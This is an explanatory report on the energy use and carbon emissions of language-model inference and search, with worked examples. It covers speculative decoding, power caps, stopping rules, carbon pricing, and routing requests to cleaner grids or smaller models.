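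Ma and colleagues measured five drafting methods on 11 models. With one request at a time, the best method for each model saved a median of 54% of decode energy. At a batch of 64, the best method saved 15–52%. The results for Qwen3-8B show why the saving shrinks:

| Requests at once | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 J per token | 1.23 J per token | 60% |
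| 64 | 0.081 J per token | 0.063 J per token | 22% |

In the large batch, 64 requests already share each reading of the weights, so less energy is left to save. The chips are also busier, so checking a wrong guess takes capacity that other requests could have used. A drafter that guesses badly, or guesses too many tokens at once, can then raise energy use. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) found two methods that increased the Vicuna-13B model's energy use even though they sped it up.

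Savings also depend on the text, because code is easier to predict than conversation. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one drafter cut energy use by 51% on code at a batch size of 64 but increased it on conversation. A saving measured on programming tasks may therefore disappear in a general chatbot.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while decode mostly waits for memory. An operator that runs them on separate machines can choose the number and speed of machines to suit each stage. The prefill machines then have to send each request's stored context to the decode machines, and too few machines in either group will delay users.

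Basit, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DualScale* on 16 H100s running Llama 3.3 70B. Their system plans the number and arrangement of machines every few minutes and adjusts the chips' clock speeds continuously. While still meeting its response-time targets, it used up to 39% less energy for prefill and up to 48% less for decode than DistServe, which also separates the stages. The savings therefore come from better planning and slower clocks rather than from the separation. Better planning alone saved up to 29% for prefill and 45% for decode.

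### Newer chips and power limits

*Where Do the Joules Go?* compared NVIDIA's B200 chip with the older H100 under the same delay limits. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The H100 sometimes used less when the limit was tight, because dividing a model among more of the older chips allowed larger batches at the required speed.

Niu and colleagues' constants suggest that the newer of the two chip generations they tested saves energy mainly by finishing sooner. Moving a gigabyte of weights takes almost the same energy on both, and the newer chip's P is higher, at about 200 watts instead of 140. The newer chip can't finish sooner if another part of the server delays it.

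Operators can also limit a chip's power, but a cap works only if the chip would otherwise exceed it. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026), an H200 rated at 700 watts drew at most 292 watts while generating answers of about 1,000 tokens, so even a 280-watt cap had little effect. Lowering the chip's clock speed cut the energy used to generate answers of up to 4,000 tokens by 20–32%, usually with little slowdown.

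That saving is probably too high for commercial services. The test software left the chip idle between operations, so the chip could run more slowly without reducing output. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* used software that removes most of those gaps and found that a smaller cut in clock speed saved 4–11% but reduced output per second by 3–7%.

A power cap that is too low can waste energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* tested a 300-watt cap on newer GPUs that normally drew about 420 watts. With a single request, the model generated text at a third of its normal speed, and the system used 2.5 times as much energy per token as it did with a 400-watt cap because it had to stay on longer. With four requests arriving each second, the 300-watt cap saved about 4%.

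### Google's 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute nearly all of the drop to better models (a factor of 23) and better use of machines (a factor of 1.4). They name most of the methods above as contributors, but don't say how much each saved.

The fall is real, but it doesn't mean that Google could do the same work with a thirty-third of the energy. As explained earlier, the "median" is the average for whichever model answers the middle prompt when Google ranks its models by energy use. Moving prompts from one model to another can change it sharply, as in this invented example:

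| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to a large model (3 Wh each) | 60% | 40% |
| Prompts to a small model (0.3 Wh each) | 40% | 60% |
| Published median | 3 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
| Average over all prompts | 1.92 Wh | 1.38 Wh |

The median falls tenfold, although neither model has improved and the average falls by only 28%. The prompts may also have changed over the year.

The starting point looks high too. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, more than twice de Vries's 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. Part of the gain may therefore have come from fixing an unusually inefficient service. But Gemini's answers probably improved during the year, which the 33-fold figure doesn't account for. To measure the gain on a fixed task, Google would have to run the same prompts through both years' systems and compare the energy needed for answers of equal quality.

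Electricity emissions per median prompt fell 47-fold by the market-based method, partly because Google bought more clean energy. By the location-based method, they would have fallen about 35-fold.

### Why the savings don't multiply

Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much further operators could cut energy use with methods already or nearly in use. Their baseline was large models running on H100s, which used a median of 0.31 watt-hours per ordinary query.

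| Improvement | Estimated range | Median query with this improvement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh |
| Serving software and routing of queries | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Chips and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |

The researchers estimate an 8- to 20-fold combined saving, based on multiplying moderate gains (1.5 × 2 × 2.5 ≈ 8 and 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20). They don't multiply the upper ends, which would give a 125-fold saving, because the methods overlap and operators have to compromise between them.

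In Ma and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, batching alone cut the energy per token 38-fold and speculative decoding alone cut it 2.5-fold. Together they cut it 49-fold, not the 96-fold expected from multiplying the two savings, because both methods save energy in the same way, by sharing each reading of the weights among several tokens.

The range of 8 to 20 is a judgement based on published results, not a measurement. Oviedo and colleagues note that Google's 33-fold fall is similar in size, but this is weak support because the fall partly reflects a changing mix of models. The estimate also shouldn't be applied to a service that has already moved to newer chips or smaller models, because that service has already made some of the saving.

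### Energy per token as a metric

Data-centre operators like energy per token because it connects electricity use to output. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes that the same machines can produce very different amounts of output depending on how their owner sets them up, which power use alone doesn't show. Energy per token also converts easily into cost or carbon. Some operators use its reciprocal, tokens per second per watt.

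The main weakness of energy per token as a metric is that a model that uses little energy per token can need more tokens, as small models often do when they reason. The metric can also understate differences between tasks on the same model. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found that Qwen 3 32B used 2.1 times as much energy per token when reasoning through science problems as in ordinary chat, because long answers fill the memory and force smaller batches. It also wrote 11 times as many tokens, so each answer took 23 times as much energy.

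Energy per token also doesn't measure the savings from stopping sooner. *Towards Green AI* (2026) tested ten models on software tasks and found that three kept generating unnecessary text. Cutting this text off saved up to 89% of the energy without worsening the models' performance on the task. Energy per token could even have risen, because the energy for reading the prompt was spread over fewer tokens.

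Energy per token works best for comparing two ways of running the same model on the same prompts, when the answers are similar in length and quality. To compare different models, an operator also needs to know how many tokens each one uses to complete the task.

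## Deciding when more search is worth its energy

However little energy each token takes, a program can keep sampling answers or revising code indefinitely, so someone has to decide when it stops. Another step is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and the cost can include a charge for carbon:

> continue while: expected value of the next step > its cost in money + its emissions × carbon price

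The carbon price is an amount of money per tonne of CO2e. It can be a tax, a company's internal charge or the social cost of carbon, which is an estimate of the damage one more tonne does.

The expected value of a search step must include the value of any later steps it makes possible. This makes no difference when attempts are independent, but in an evolutionary search, a program that scores badly may still contain an idea that leads to a better one.

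### A worked example

Suppose a right answer is worth $1, each attempt costs 2 cents, and a checker recognises right answers. Each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, as in the earlier coverage example. Each attempt also uses 3.91 watt-hours and emits 1.35 grams, which adds 0.03 cents to its cost at an illustrative carbon price of $190 a tonne.

If the user has to order all the attempts at once, the value of each one is the amount it adds to coverage:

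| Attempt | Added coverage | Value | Cost, including carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 points | 20 cents | 2.03 cents |
| 5th | 8.2 points | 8.2 cents | 2.03 cents |
| 11th | 2.1 points | 2.1 cents | 2.03 cents |
| 12th | 1.7 points | 1.7 cents | 2.03 cents |

The user should request 11 attempts, which gives 91% coverage. The best choice would still be 11 attempts at any carbon price from zero up to about $1,100 a tonne.

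Making the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first right answer gives the same coverage with an average of 4.6 attempts. But stopping after 11 failures would then be a mistake, because if every attempt really has a 20% chance, the twelfth is still worth 20 cents.

In practice, failures suggest that a question is too hard for the model. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success on half the questions and no chance on the rest. For a question picked at random, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 20% at first, 7% after three failures and 1.8% after six. By then, another attempt is worth less than 2 cents, so the user should give up.

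### Prices, budgets and frontiers

An operator can instead set a fixed carbon budget and look for the best way to divide it among questions. Suppose the budget allows six attempts on two questions, and each attempt has an 80% chance of success on one question and 20% on the other. Three attempts on each would solve 1.48 questions on average, while two on the easier question and four on the harder one would solve 1.55.

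A seventh attempt would be worth 8.2 cents and cost 2 cents. An operator who refuses it gives up a net 6.2 cents to avoid 1.35 grams of emissions, which is equivalent to a carbon price of about $46,000 a tonne. Any budget that stops worthwhile work implies a carbon price in the same way.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this link between budgets and prices, known as Lagrangian duality, to divide a fixed amount of computation among questions. On three models, its method scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher than dividing the computation equally. The same mathematics would work for a carbon budget.

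A third approach, which needs no price or budget, is to compare the quality and emissions of each option and discard any that another option matches or beats on both. The remaining options form a Pareto frontier, which gives the best available quality for each level of emissions.

Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026), in *Green Code or Costly Code?*, provide data for such a frontier. They had 11 open models write programs for 1,000 short problems and then revise each program five times to make it faster. They metered the server's processors, memory and GPUs, and converted the energy at 217 grams per kilowatt-hour. With standard settings, four models are on the frontier:

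| Model | Problems solved | Emissions | Extra emissions per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 513 | 53 g | 0.1 g |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 668 | 96 g | 0.3 g |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 786 | 140 g | 0.4 g |
| Qwen3.5-27B (dense) | 810 | 387 g | 10 g |

The decision depends on the last column, because solving each of the 24 additional problems emits about 10 grams, even though the last model's average is only 0.5 grams per problem solved. At $190 a tonne, 10 grams costs a fifth of a cent, so a user who values correct programs at all would probably still pay the carbon charge.

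### When the benefit is saved energy

As with AlphaEvolve's discoveries, improving code saves more energy than it uses only if people run the code often enough. Emami and colleagues compared the revised programs with top-rated human solutions and calculated how many runs that would take.

In 38 of 44 combinations of model and settings, the model's programs used more energy per run than the human ones, so they could never break even. The other six combinations needed a median of about 210,000 runs per program to break even. Three of those six solved fewer than 13% of the problems, so they are poor evidence of a benefit.

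The human solutions set a high standard, and a company's existing code may be much worse. Revision saved an average of 0.09 joules per run compared with the models' own first drafts. The models used roughly 2,000 joules per problem, so even by this measure a program would have to run more than 20,000 times to break even. The programs were written in Python and finished in under a second, so the result doesn't rule out savings on software that runs continuously on thousands of machines.

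### Stopping when the answers are good enough

The simplest limit is a cap on the length of each answer. When Emami and colleagues halved the cap from 2,048 tokens to 1,024, energy use fell by 5–72%. Qwen3.5-27B used 15% less energy, and its success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. GLM-4.7-Flash saved the most energy, but its success rate fell from 25% to 9%. A cap needs testing on each model because it cuts off useful work as well as waste.

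A system that takes a vote among sampled answers can stop sampling when the winner is clear. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a rule called ASC, which estimates the probability that the leading answer is really more common than the runner-up. With a threshold of 95%, four identical answers are enough to stop. If one answer disagrees, the leader needs six votes. The rule draws more samples when the model's answers vary, but it also stops quickly when the model keeps making the same mistake.

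Other systems score each answer and keep the best. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the "Pandora's box" problem from economics, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and can keep only one. If every box has the same known distribution of prizes, the best strategy is to calculate a threshold τ and stop at the first prize that reaches it:

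> expected amount by which the next score exceeds τ = cost of one more sample

Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the energy for each sample is worth as much as a gain of 0.005 points. The threshold for stopping is then 0.9, and the search takes ten samples on average. If the energy per sample doubles, the threshold falls to 0.86 and the average to about seven.

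In practice, the distribution of scores isn't known in advance, and typical scores vary between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate the threshold from the scores so far, erring on the high side to avoid stopping too soon, and judge each score against the top 1% for that prompt. On two sets of chat prompts, their method matched the quality of generating a fixed number of samples while using 15–35% fewer samples.

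*ATEST* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) includes energy in the decision directly. Its controller starts with one answer and can go on to three, four, six and eight. Before each step, it estimates how much more certain the new answers would make the vote and divides this by the predicted GPU energy. It continues only if this ratio exceeds a threshold and the energy fits within a budget shared by all the queries. After each step, it corrects its energy prediction using the measured energy.

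The test used an A100 GPU that was also running other jobs. Generating four answers to a school-level mathematics problem used 122 joules when the GPU was otherwise idle and 456 when it was busy. Under heavy load, a version that relied on measurements made in advance ran short of energy and did not answer 42% of the questions, so it got 44% right. The version that kept updating its predictions answered every question, got 60% right and used 15% less energy per query.

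Part of that rise from 122 to 456 joules comes from how the energy is counted. Kashaniyan and Jannesari attribute to each query all the energy the GPU uses while the query runs, including energy used for other jobs. Skipping an answer on a busy GPU would therefore save less electricity than their figures imply. Generating answers in small steps also loses some of the energy savings from batching.

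Adaptive methods don't always use less computation overall. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026), the adaptive system raised a small Llama model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 44% to 65%, but used more computation than a single direct answer. It saved computation only compared with fixed strategies that reached the same accuracy. The benefit also depends on how reliably the checker rejects wrong answers. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) calculates how often the checker can accept wrong answers before moving samples between problems stops being better than sharing them equally.

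### Setting width and depth

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of dividing a search budget between width and depth on 40 programming-contest problems. Each search could use 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, about $4 at list price.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Many programs, none revised | 96 | 1,426 |
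| Several attempts of six rounds each | 54 | 1,560 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Evolution with an archive (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1,402 |

Searches of moderate width and depth did best. Their lead over unrevised programs and ShinkaEvolve was statistically clear. Their lead over the single chain was less certain, and there was no clear difference between the two when the searches could test their programs on 50 public cases instead of five.

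Xu and colleagues also tested rules for ending stalled attempts and found no clear gain. One rule, used in a search they call FlashEvolve, ended an attempt after two rounds without improvement. On one problem, 9 of 18 runs scored zero because the first program failed every test, later attempts started from it, and the rule ended each attempt before the model could repair the program. The single chain, which did not stop early, produced many valid programs for the same problem.

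They then tried always choosing the action with the highest expected gain per token, which is close to the rule at the start of this section. This scored lowest of the searches on ten recent contests. The principle is still right, but applying it requires a good forecast of the gain, and forecasts for program search are poor.

Gains from more search don't shrink steadily. On a subset of ten problems, FlashEvolve gained 49 points when its budget rose from 300,000 to 600,000 tokens. The next 600,000 tokens added 45 points, and the 600,000 after that added 70. With three runs per budget, the larger final gain may be chance, but someone who extrapolated from the earlier slowdown would have stopped before reaching it.

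### Sending easier steps to cheaper models

Trying a small model first, and a large one only if the small one fails, can also reduce the energy used per step. With a reliable checker, this saves energy on average if the small model's success rate is higher than the ratio of its energy use to the large model's. For example, a small model that uses a tenth of the large model's energy and solves 60% of tasks cuts average energy use to half that of the large model alone (0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5).

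FrugalEvo applies a similar division of labour to program search. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalEvo*, give the planning to an expensive model and the coding to a cheap one:

1. The cheap model improves the starting program until it stalls.
2. The expensive model proposes several different strategies in one call.
3. The cheap model writes a trial version of each, and the system ranks them by score.
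4. The cheap model refines the best strategy until it stalls, then moves to the next.
5. When the strategies run out, the expensive model proposes new ones.

The prompts begin with the text that changes least, so the provider can reuse its cache. The search continues until it has used up its budget.

Chen and colleagues compare searches by plotting the best score so far against the money spent and measuring the area under the curve. A search scores higher if it finds good programs early, and the measure would work equally well with emissions in place of money. With each of two pairs of models, FrugalEvo had the largest area on at least nine of ten mathematical and systems tasks. On a circle-packing problem, it cost $1.68 with one pair and $0.55 with the other, and matched or beat systems that cost about $50 per search.

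Much of the advantage seems to come simply from using a cheap model. The rival methods used only GPT-5.6 Terra, whose tokens cost ten times as much as those of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows average scores on a signal-processing task with a $2 budget.

| Search | Score |
|---|---|
| FrugalEvo with both models | 0.778 |
| FrugalEvo with only the cheap model | 0.749 |
| AdaEvolve, the best rival, with only the expensive model | 0.720 |
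| FrugalEvo with only the expensive model | 0.685 |

FrugalEvo did worse than AdaEvolve when both used the same expensive model. Chen and colleagues didn't test the competing methods with the cheap model, so it is unclear how much FrugalEvo's design contributes.

FrugalEvo minimises dollar cost, and its effect on energy is unknown. Luna costs a tenth as much as Terra per token, but if it used a third as much energy, replacing one Terra call with five similar Luna calls would halve the cost and increase energy use by two-thirds. The search also always spends its whole budget, so better efficiency lowers emissions only if the user lowers the budget too.

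### An energy term in training

Das, Joshi and Ghosh (2026), in *Can We Optimize the Performance-Carbon Emission Break-Even Point?*, try to reduce the energy of every later answer by changing how a model learns. During fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, an algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a quantity called the loss. They add an energy term to it:

> loss = task error + λ × estimated inference energy + μ × a general penalty

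A larger weight λ makes the algorithm accept more error in return for lower estimated energy use. The researchers estimated energy use from the size of the parameters, the amount of arithmetic and the memory used, and fitted the estimate to three energy measurements per model.

Das and colleagues tested three models on three subjects each. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, inference emissions changed by between −3.5% and +3.3%, with an average fall of about 0.5%. They define success as accuracy that is no lower and emissions that rise by no more than 2%. They count five successes in nine, though six of their published results meet that definition.

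These changes are small enough to be ordinary variation between measurements. It's also unclear how the method would save energy. For two of the models, the energy estimate depends only on the amount of arithmetic, which is calculated from the dimensions of the model's internal data. Fine-tuning changes the parameter values but not those dimensions, so the algorithm can do little to reduce the energy term. Using a smaller model or generating fewer tokens has a far larger effect.

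### When money, tokens, energy and carbon disagree

Each of these methods reduces a quantity that usually, but not always, rises and falls with carbon emissions. None of them takes into account the actual emissions from generating electricity when the method runs.

| Method | What it tries to save | Why carbon can differ |
|---|---|---|
| ASC | Answers | A server with spare capacity can write several answers for little more energy than one |
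| Kalayci and colleagues | Whatever cost the user assigns to a sample | The user may leave emissions out of the cost |
| ATEST | GPU energy | It ignores the rest of the server and the source of the electricity |
| Xu and colleagues' comparison | Tokens | Output tokens take more energy than input tokens |
| FrugalEvo | Dollars | Prices include profits and discounts |
| Das and colleagues | Estimated energy | The estimate may not match measured energy |

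Saving money doesn't always save as much energy. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for a cache read, but the research on agents described earlier suggests that a cache read uses closer to 17–32% of the energy of processing uncached input. Redesigning prompts to use the cache therefore saves a smaller share of energy than of money. An off-peak discount can halve the bill without saving any energy, and moving a job to a cleaner grid can cut its emissions without changing the number of tokens or amount of energy it uses.

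ATEST would be the easiest of these methods to make carbon-aware. An operator could multiply its energy prediction by the grid's current carbon intensity and set the threshold in grams of CO2 instead of joules.

### Whether a carbon price changes the decision

The AlphaEvolve search for game-playing algorithms emitted an estimated 148 kg. Li and colleagues estimate that one run cost about $5,400 at list prices, including $4,950 for output tokens. A carbon price of $190 a tonne would add about $28, or 0.5%.

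This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Including the upper estimates for reading input, testing programs and idle machines would raise the emissions to about 260 kg and the charge to $50, still less than 1% of the bill. The carbon price would have to be about $3,650 a tonne for emissions of 148 kg to add 10% to the bill.

A 0.5% increase in cost hardly affects when to stop searching. Someone willing to pay $5,400 for a search would almost certainly pay $5,428. In the Pandora's box example, the increase shortens the average search from 10 samples to 9.98.

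Cutting unnecessary tokens has a much larger effect, and users already have a financial reason to do it. Stopping this search a fifth sooner would save about $1,080 and 30 kg of CO2e. Users who pay by the token can therefore usually control emissions by controlling cost, except where prices don't reflect energy use.

The charge matters more to the operator buying the electricity than to its customers, who would barely notice it. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, $190 a tonne comes to 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the operator pays 8 cents (an invented figure), the charge would raise its cost of power by more than 80%. That could change which chips it buys and where it builds.

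One objection to a price per tonne is that it does not reflect the limits of the grid. If a local network has no spare capacity, extra demand at a busy hour may delay another customer's connection or keep an old power station open. These effects depend on when and where a computer draws power. A single search uses too little electricity to matter to the grid, but a million would use 430 gigawatt-hours, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. A carbon charge would still add only 0.5% to the bill for each search, so it would do little to limit their total electricity use. Higher electricity prices at busy hours, or limits on a data centre's power use, would address the problem more directly.

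A company with a fixed carbon budget could similarly object that a price of $190 a tonne may not reduce computing enough to keep it within that budget. The company could raise its internal price until emissions fit, but deterring valuable searches might take thousands of dollars a tonne. It would probably do better to look for cheaper cuts first, such as cleaner electricity or smaller models. An absolute limit is still a useful safeguard, because individually worthwhile searches can together exceed the budget.

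### Providers that profit from extra samples

So far, this section has assumed that the person who decides when to stop the search also pays for it. A provider that runs the search and charges for each token or sample may earn more by continuing.

Qiu and colleagues show that publishing a stopping rule doesn't remove this incentive. A dishonest provider could still generate needless answers and present the results so that each one seems necessary under the rule. Even the most powerful statistical test of a single set of answers often fails to detect this. In simulations with three models, the provider could add few or no answers to most questions. But on hard mathematics problems, it could add hundreds or thousands to a minority of questions, which raised the average to between 70 and 101 extra answers per question.

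The study shows that providers could do this, but not that any of them do. The method wastes electricity as well as the customer's money, and so adds to emissions, because the model actually generates the extra answers. Billing for tokens that were never generated would cheat the customer without using electricity.

Checking many questions together would make repeated overcharging harder to hide. For open models, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm what the provider ran. Competition and a shortage of chips also give providers some reason to avoid waste.

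Changing what customers pay for would remove the incentive more directly. Under a flat subscription, the provider pays for extra samples, but the customer has no financial reason to ask for fewer. A fixed price per completed task gives the provider a reason to stop as soon as it can, which may be too early, so the customer needs a reliable way to check the result.

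## Running work where and when electricity is cleaner

A computing job can emit less without using less electricity if it runs when or where the power stations are cleaner. Operators can delay the job, pause it when electricity is dirtier, or send it to a data centre on another grid.

### Which AI work can wait or move

Developers can usually pause training because they already save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's state that let them resume after a failure. They can stop a months-long run for an evening, though this leaves many expensive chips idle. Moving the run to another location is harder because they would have to copy its data and find enough free chips there.

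An operator can pause a program search between proposals, or pause the generation of synthetic training data, until cleaner electricity is available. Live chat users expect an answer within seconds, so the operator can't delay their requests, but can send them to another region if a data centre there has the model loaded and a machine free.

### A worked example

Suppose a program search needs three hours of computing and uses 10 kWh in each. It is ready to start at 18:00, and its owner wants the result by 02:00. The local grid has these invented carbon intensities:

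| Hour starting | 18:00 | 19:00 | 20:00 | 21:00 | 22:00 | 23:00 | 00:00 | 01:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g/kWh | 500 | 520 | 480 | 300 | 250 | 350 | 240 | 260 |

The owner has four options:

| Plan | Emissions | Saving | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | 15.0 kg | – | – |
| Wait until 22:00 and run without a break | 8.4 kg | 44% | 4 hours |
| Start at 22:00 but pause from 23:00 to midnight | 7.5 kg | 50% | 5 hours |
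| Start at once on another grid, at 200 g/kWh | 6.0 kg | 60% | None |

These savings may not be real, because the table uses average carbon intensities, not marginal ones. If gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour meet any extra demand on both grids all evening, every plan adds the same 13.5 kg. The same doubt applies to most of the results below.

### Early results

Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues (2021), in *Let's Wait Awhile*, simulated shifting the timing of computing jobs on the 2020 grids of Germany, Great Britain, France and California. In one test, a half-hour job that normally ran at 1 am could run up to eight hours earlier or later. Emissions fell by 34% in California, where the job could be delayed until solar power was available in the morning, but by only 4% in France, where the largely nuclear supply is clean at all hours.

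They also simulated a real machine-learning project, in which researchers at NVIDIA had run 3,387 jobs and used 325 megawatt-hours. The savings depended on when the researchers needed their results and whether the jobs could pause:

| Results needed by | Jobs run without a break | Jobs can pause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 am on the next working day | 2.5–6.3% | 5.7–8.5% |
| 9 am on the next Monday or Thursday | 6.1–14.4% | 13.3–18.9% |

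The ranges cover the four regions. Much of the gain from the later deadlines came from running at weekends, when demand falls and fossil-fuel plants produce less.

*Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a system Google tried on real machines to shift when flexible jobs run. It forecasts the next day's carbon intensity and demand, then limits how much computing these jobs can reserve in each hour. Flexible jobs, such as video processing and some machine learning, still have to finish within 24 hours. The limits don't affect Search, Maps or cloud customers' machines.

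The researchers tested the system in a randomised trial in early 2021. Each day, every cluster of machines had a 50% chance of being selected for load shifting. Shifting lowered average power use by 1–2% in the hours with the highest carbon intensity.

They didn't convert this into a carbon saving, because the result depends on the accounting method. The saving is probably small. Moving 2% of the electricity used in those hours to hours that are half as carbon-intensive would cut their emissions by 1%, and the whole day's emissions by less.

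Both teams used average carbon intensities. Wiesner and colleagues examined marginal intensities but judged them too uncertain to use in practice. Google's researchers argue that grid operators decide a day ahead which power plants will run, so a data centre that predictably uses less power in hours when electricity is dirtier can change that plan. This is a reasonable defence of using averages, but the trial didn't test it, and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of the best signal needs more study.

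Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to 123 regions in *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting*. They found that practical savings fall well short of the ideal because jobs have deadlines, users won't accept long delays and clean regions have limited spare capacity. Simple scheduling rules captured most of the available benefit. They also expect shifting work to save less as grids get cleaner, which is consistent with the small savings in France.

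### Spare capacity and idle chips

Shifting work requires free machines at the cleaner time or place. In Wiesner and colleagues' simulation of the NVIDIA project, up to 64 jobs ran at once, compared with 45 without shifting. A team that could run only 45 at once would have to accept a smaller saving or buy more GPUs, and making those GPUs causes emissions.

Google's TPU v6e shows how much this can matter. Schneider and colleagues' figures imply that the chip and its share of the server draw about 0.3 kilowatts. Its embodied emissions come to 316 grams a day over six years. Suppose the grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour for half of each day and 300 for the other half. A company whose chips are always busy could buy a second set and do all its work in the cleaner half:

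| Emissions per original chip per day | Run all day | Twice the chips, cleaner half only |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2,520 g | 2,160 g |
| Embodied | 316 g | 632 g |
| Total | 2,836 g | 2,792 g |

The saving is less than 2%, and it requires the company to switch the chips off when they aren't working. If they idled at 45% of full power, as Google's average server does, they would add almost 1,300 grams, and the plan would increase emissions.

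The objection is much weaker when the machines would otherwise sit idle. A service with enough chips for its busiest hour has spare ones at night, and using them adds no embodied emissions. Google's system minimises a weighted sum of emissions and each cluster's peak power, so it avoids moving so much work into the clean hours that the company would need to build more capacity.

There are other costs too. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues point out that carbon-aware operation can slow work down and raise its price.

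### A live test on two grids

Bernhard and Yardimci (2026), in *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, tested shifting in place with real GPUs. Both work for Solyx AI, the company that makes the router they tested. The router normally sends each request to a machine according to how busy the machines are. The carbon-aware version multiplies each machine's weight by:

> 1 − w × carbon intensity of its region, on a scale from 0 to 1

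Setting w = 0 leaves the router unchanged. At w = 1, a region with an intensity of 0.4 keeps 60% of its normal weight, and one with an intensity of 0.8 keeps 20%.

Researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B for about 48 hours on one A100 GPU in Arizona and another in Virginia, using estimates of marginal emissions. The strongest carbon setting raised Arizona's share of the traffic from 56% to 63% and cut GPU emissions per request by 1.45%. The time within which 95% of requests finished rose from 18.7 to 20.9 seconds, on a system they had deliberately overloaded.

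Bernhard and Yardimci say the emissions result doesn't generalise. The test covered only two days and two grids, and the ordinary and carbon-aware versions shared the same GPUs, so each affected the other's queues. The test does show that a router can move live requests in response to a carbon signal without failing to send them.

In a simulation of 19 US regions using marginal emissions from July 2025 to July 2026, a mild policy like the one in the live test cut emissions by 23%. A more aggressive policy, which filled the cleanest region first, cut them by 51%.

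These are upper limits, because the simulated router knew each hour's emissions in advance. The aggressive policy also let one region take half of all requests, more than nine times its normal share. Much of its saving came from hours when a region's marginal emissions were counted as zero because it was discarding surplus solar or wind power. Zero is correct only while the surplus exceeds the extra load. When the researchers replaced the zeros with each region's typical marginal figure, the saving fell from 51% to 34%.

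Favouring regions with low annual average carbon intensity, without tracking hourly changes, achieved about 60% of the aggressive policy's emissions reduction. This supports Sukprasert and colleagues' finding that simple rules achieve most of the reduction.

Bernhard and Yardimci also found two ways in which a carbon-aware router can go wrong:

- **Comparing the wrong numbers.** They first used an index that ranks a region's emissions against its own forecast. Dallas, at about 568 grams per kilowatt-hour, was having a dirty hour by its own standards, while Atlanta, at 603, was having a more ordinary one. The router therefore favoured Atlanta, although Dallas was cleaner.
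- **Leaving clean machines underused.** An H100 used 3.37 joules per output token with few requests and 0.104 when full. A nearly empty machine on a clean grid can therefore emit more per token than a busy one on a dirty grid.

### How GAR chooses a model

A router can also cut emissions by choosing a smaller model. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *GAR*, treat this as constrained optimisation, which means minimising one quantity while keeping others within limits. Their router, Green-Aware Routing, handles each request in four steps:

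1. It predicts each model's chance of answering correctly, its delay and its emissions at the grid's current carbon intensity.
2. It rules out models that fall below a minimum accuracy or exceed a maximum delay. If none qualifies, it uses the one that comes closest.
3. It picks one of the remaining models. The simplest version picks the one with the lowest emissions.
4. It records the emissions of the answer and compares recent requests with a carbon budget.

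The best-performing version replaces the simple choice in step 3 with a score, and picks the model with the lowest:

> score = a × (1 − chance of a correct answer) + b × (delay ÷ maximum delay) + λ × (emissions ÷ budget per request)

The weights a and b are fixed, but λ changes after every request. It acts as a carbon price, rising when the last 100 requests have exceeded their budget and falling, though never below zero, when they have stayed under it:

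> change in λ = 0.05 × (recent emissions − budget) ÷ budget

Suppose the budget is 1 gram per request, a is 1 and two models are equally fast. The large one has a 90% chance of being right and emits 2.4 grams, so it scores 0.1 + 2.4λ. The small one has an 80% chance and emits 0.6 grams, so it scores 0.2 + 0.6λ. The router picks the large model when λ is zero and the small one once λ passes 0.056. If recent requests are 20% over budget, λ rises by 0.01 with each request, so the router switches after six requests.

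Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested GAR with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Emissions per request | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 74.1% | 2.75 g | 426 ms |
| Always the smallest model | 59.2% | 0.48 g | 769 ms |
| GAR with a rolling budget | 73.7% | 0.71 g | 703 ms |

GAR cut emissions by 74% compared with the largest model, with almost the same accuracy. However, the test doesn't separate the effect of choosing smaller models from that of responding to the grid. Smaller models probably account for most of the reduction, since the largest used more than five times as much energy per token as the smallest.

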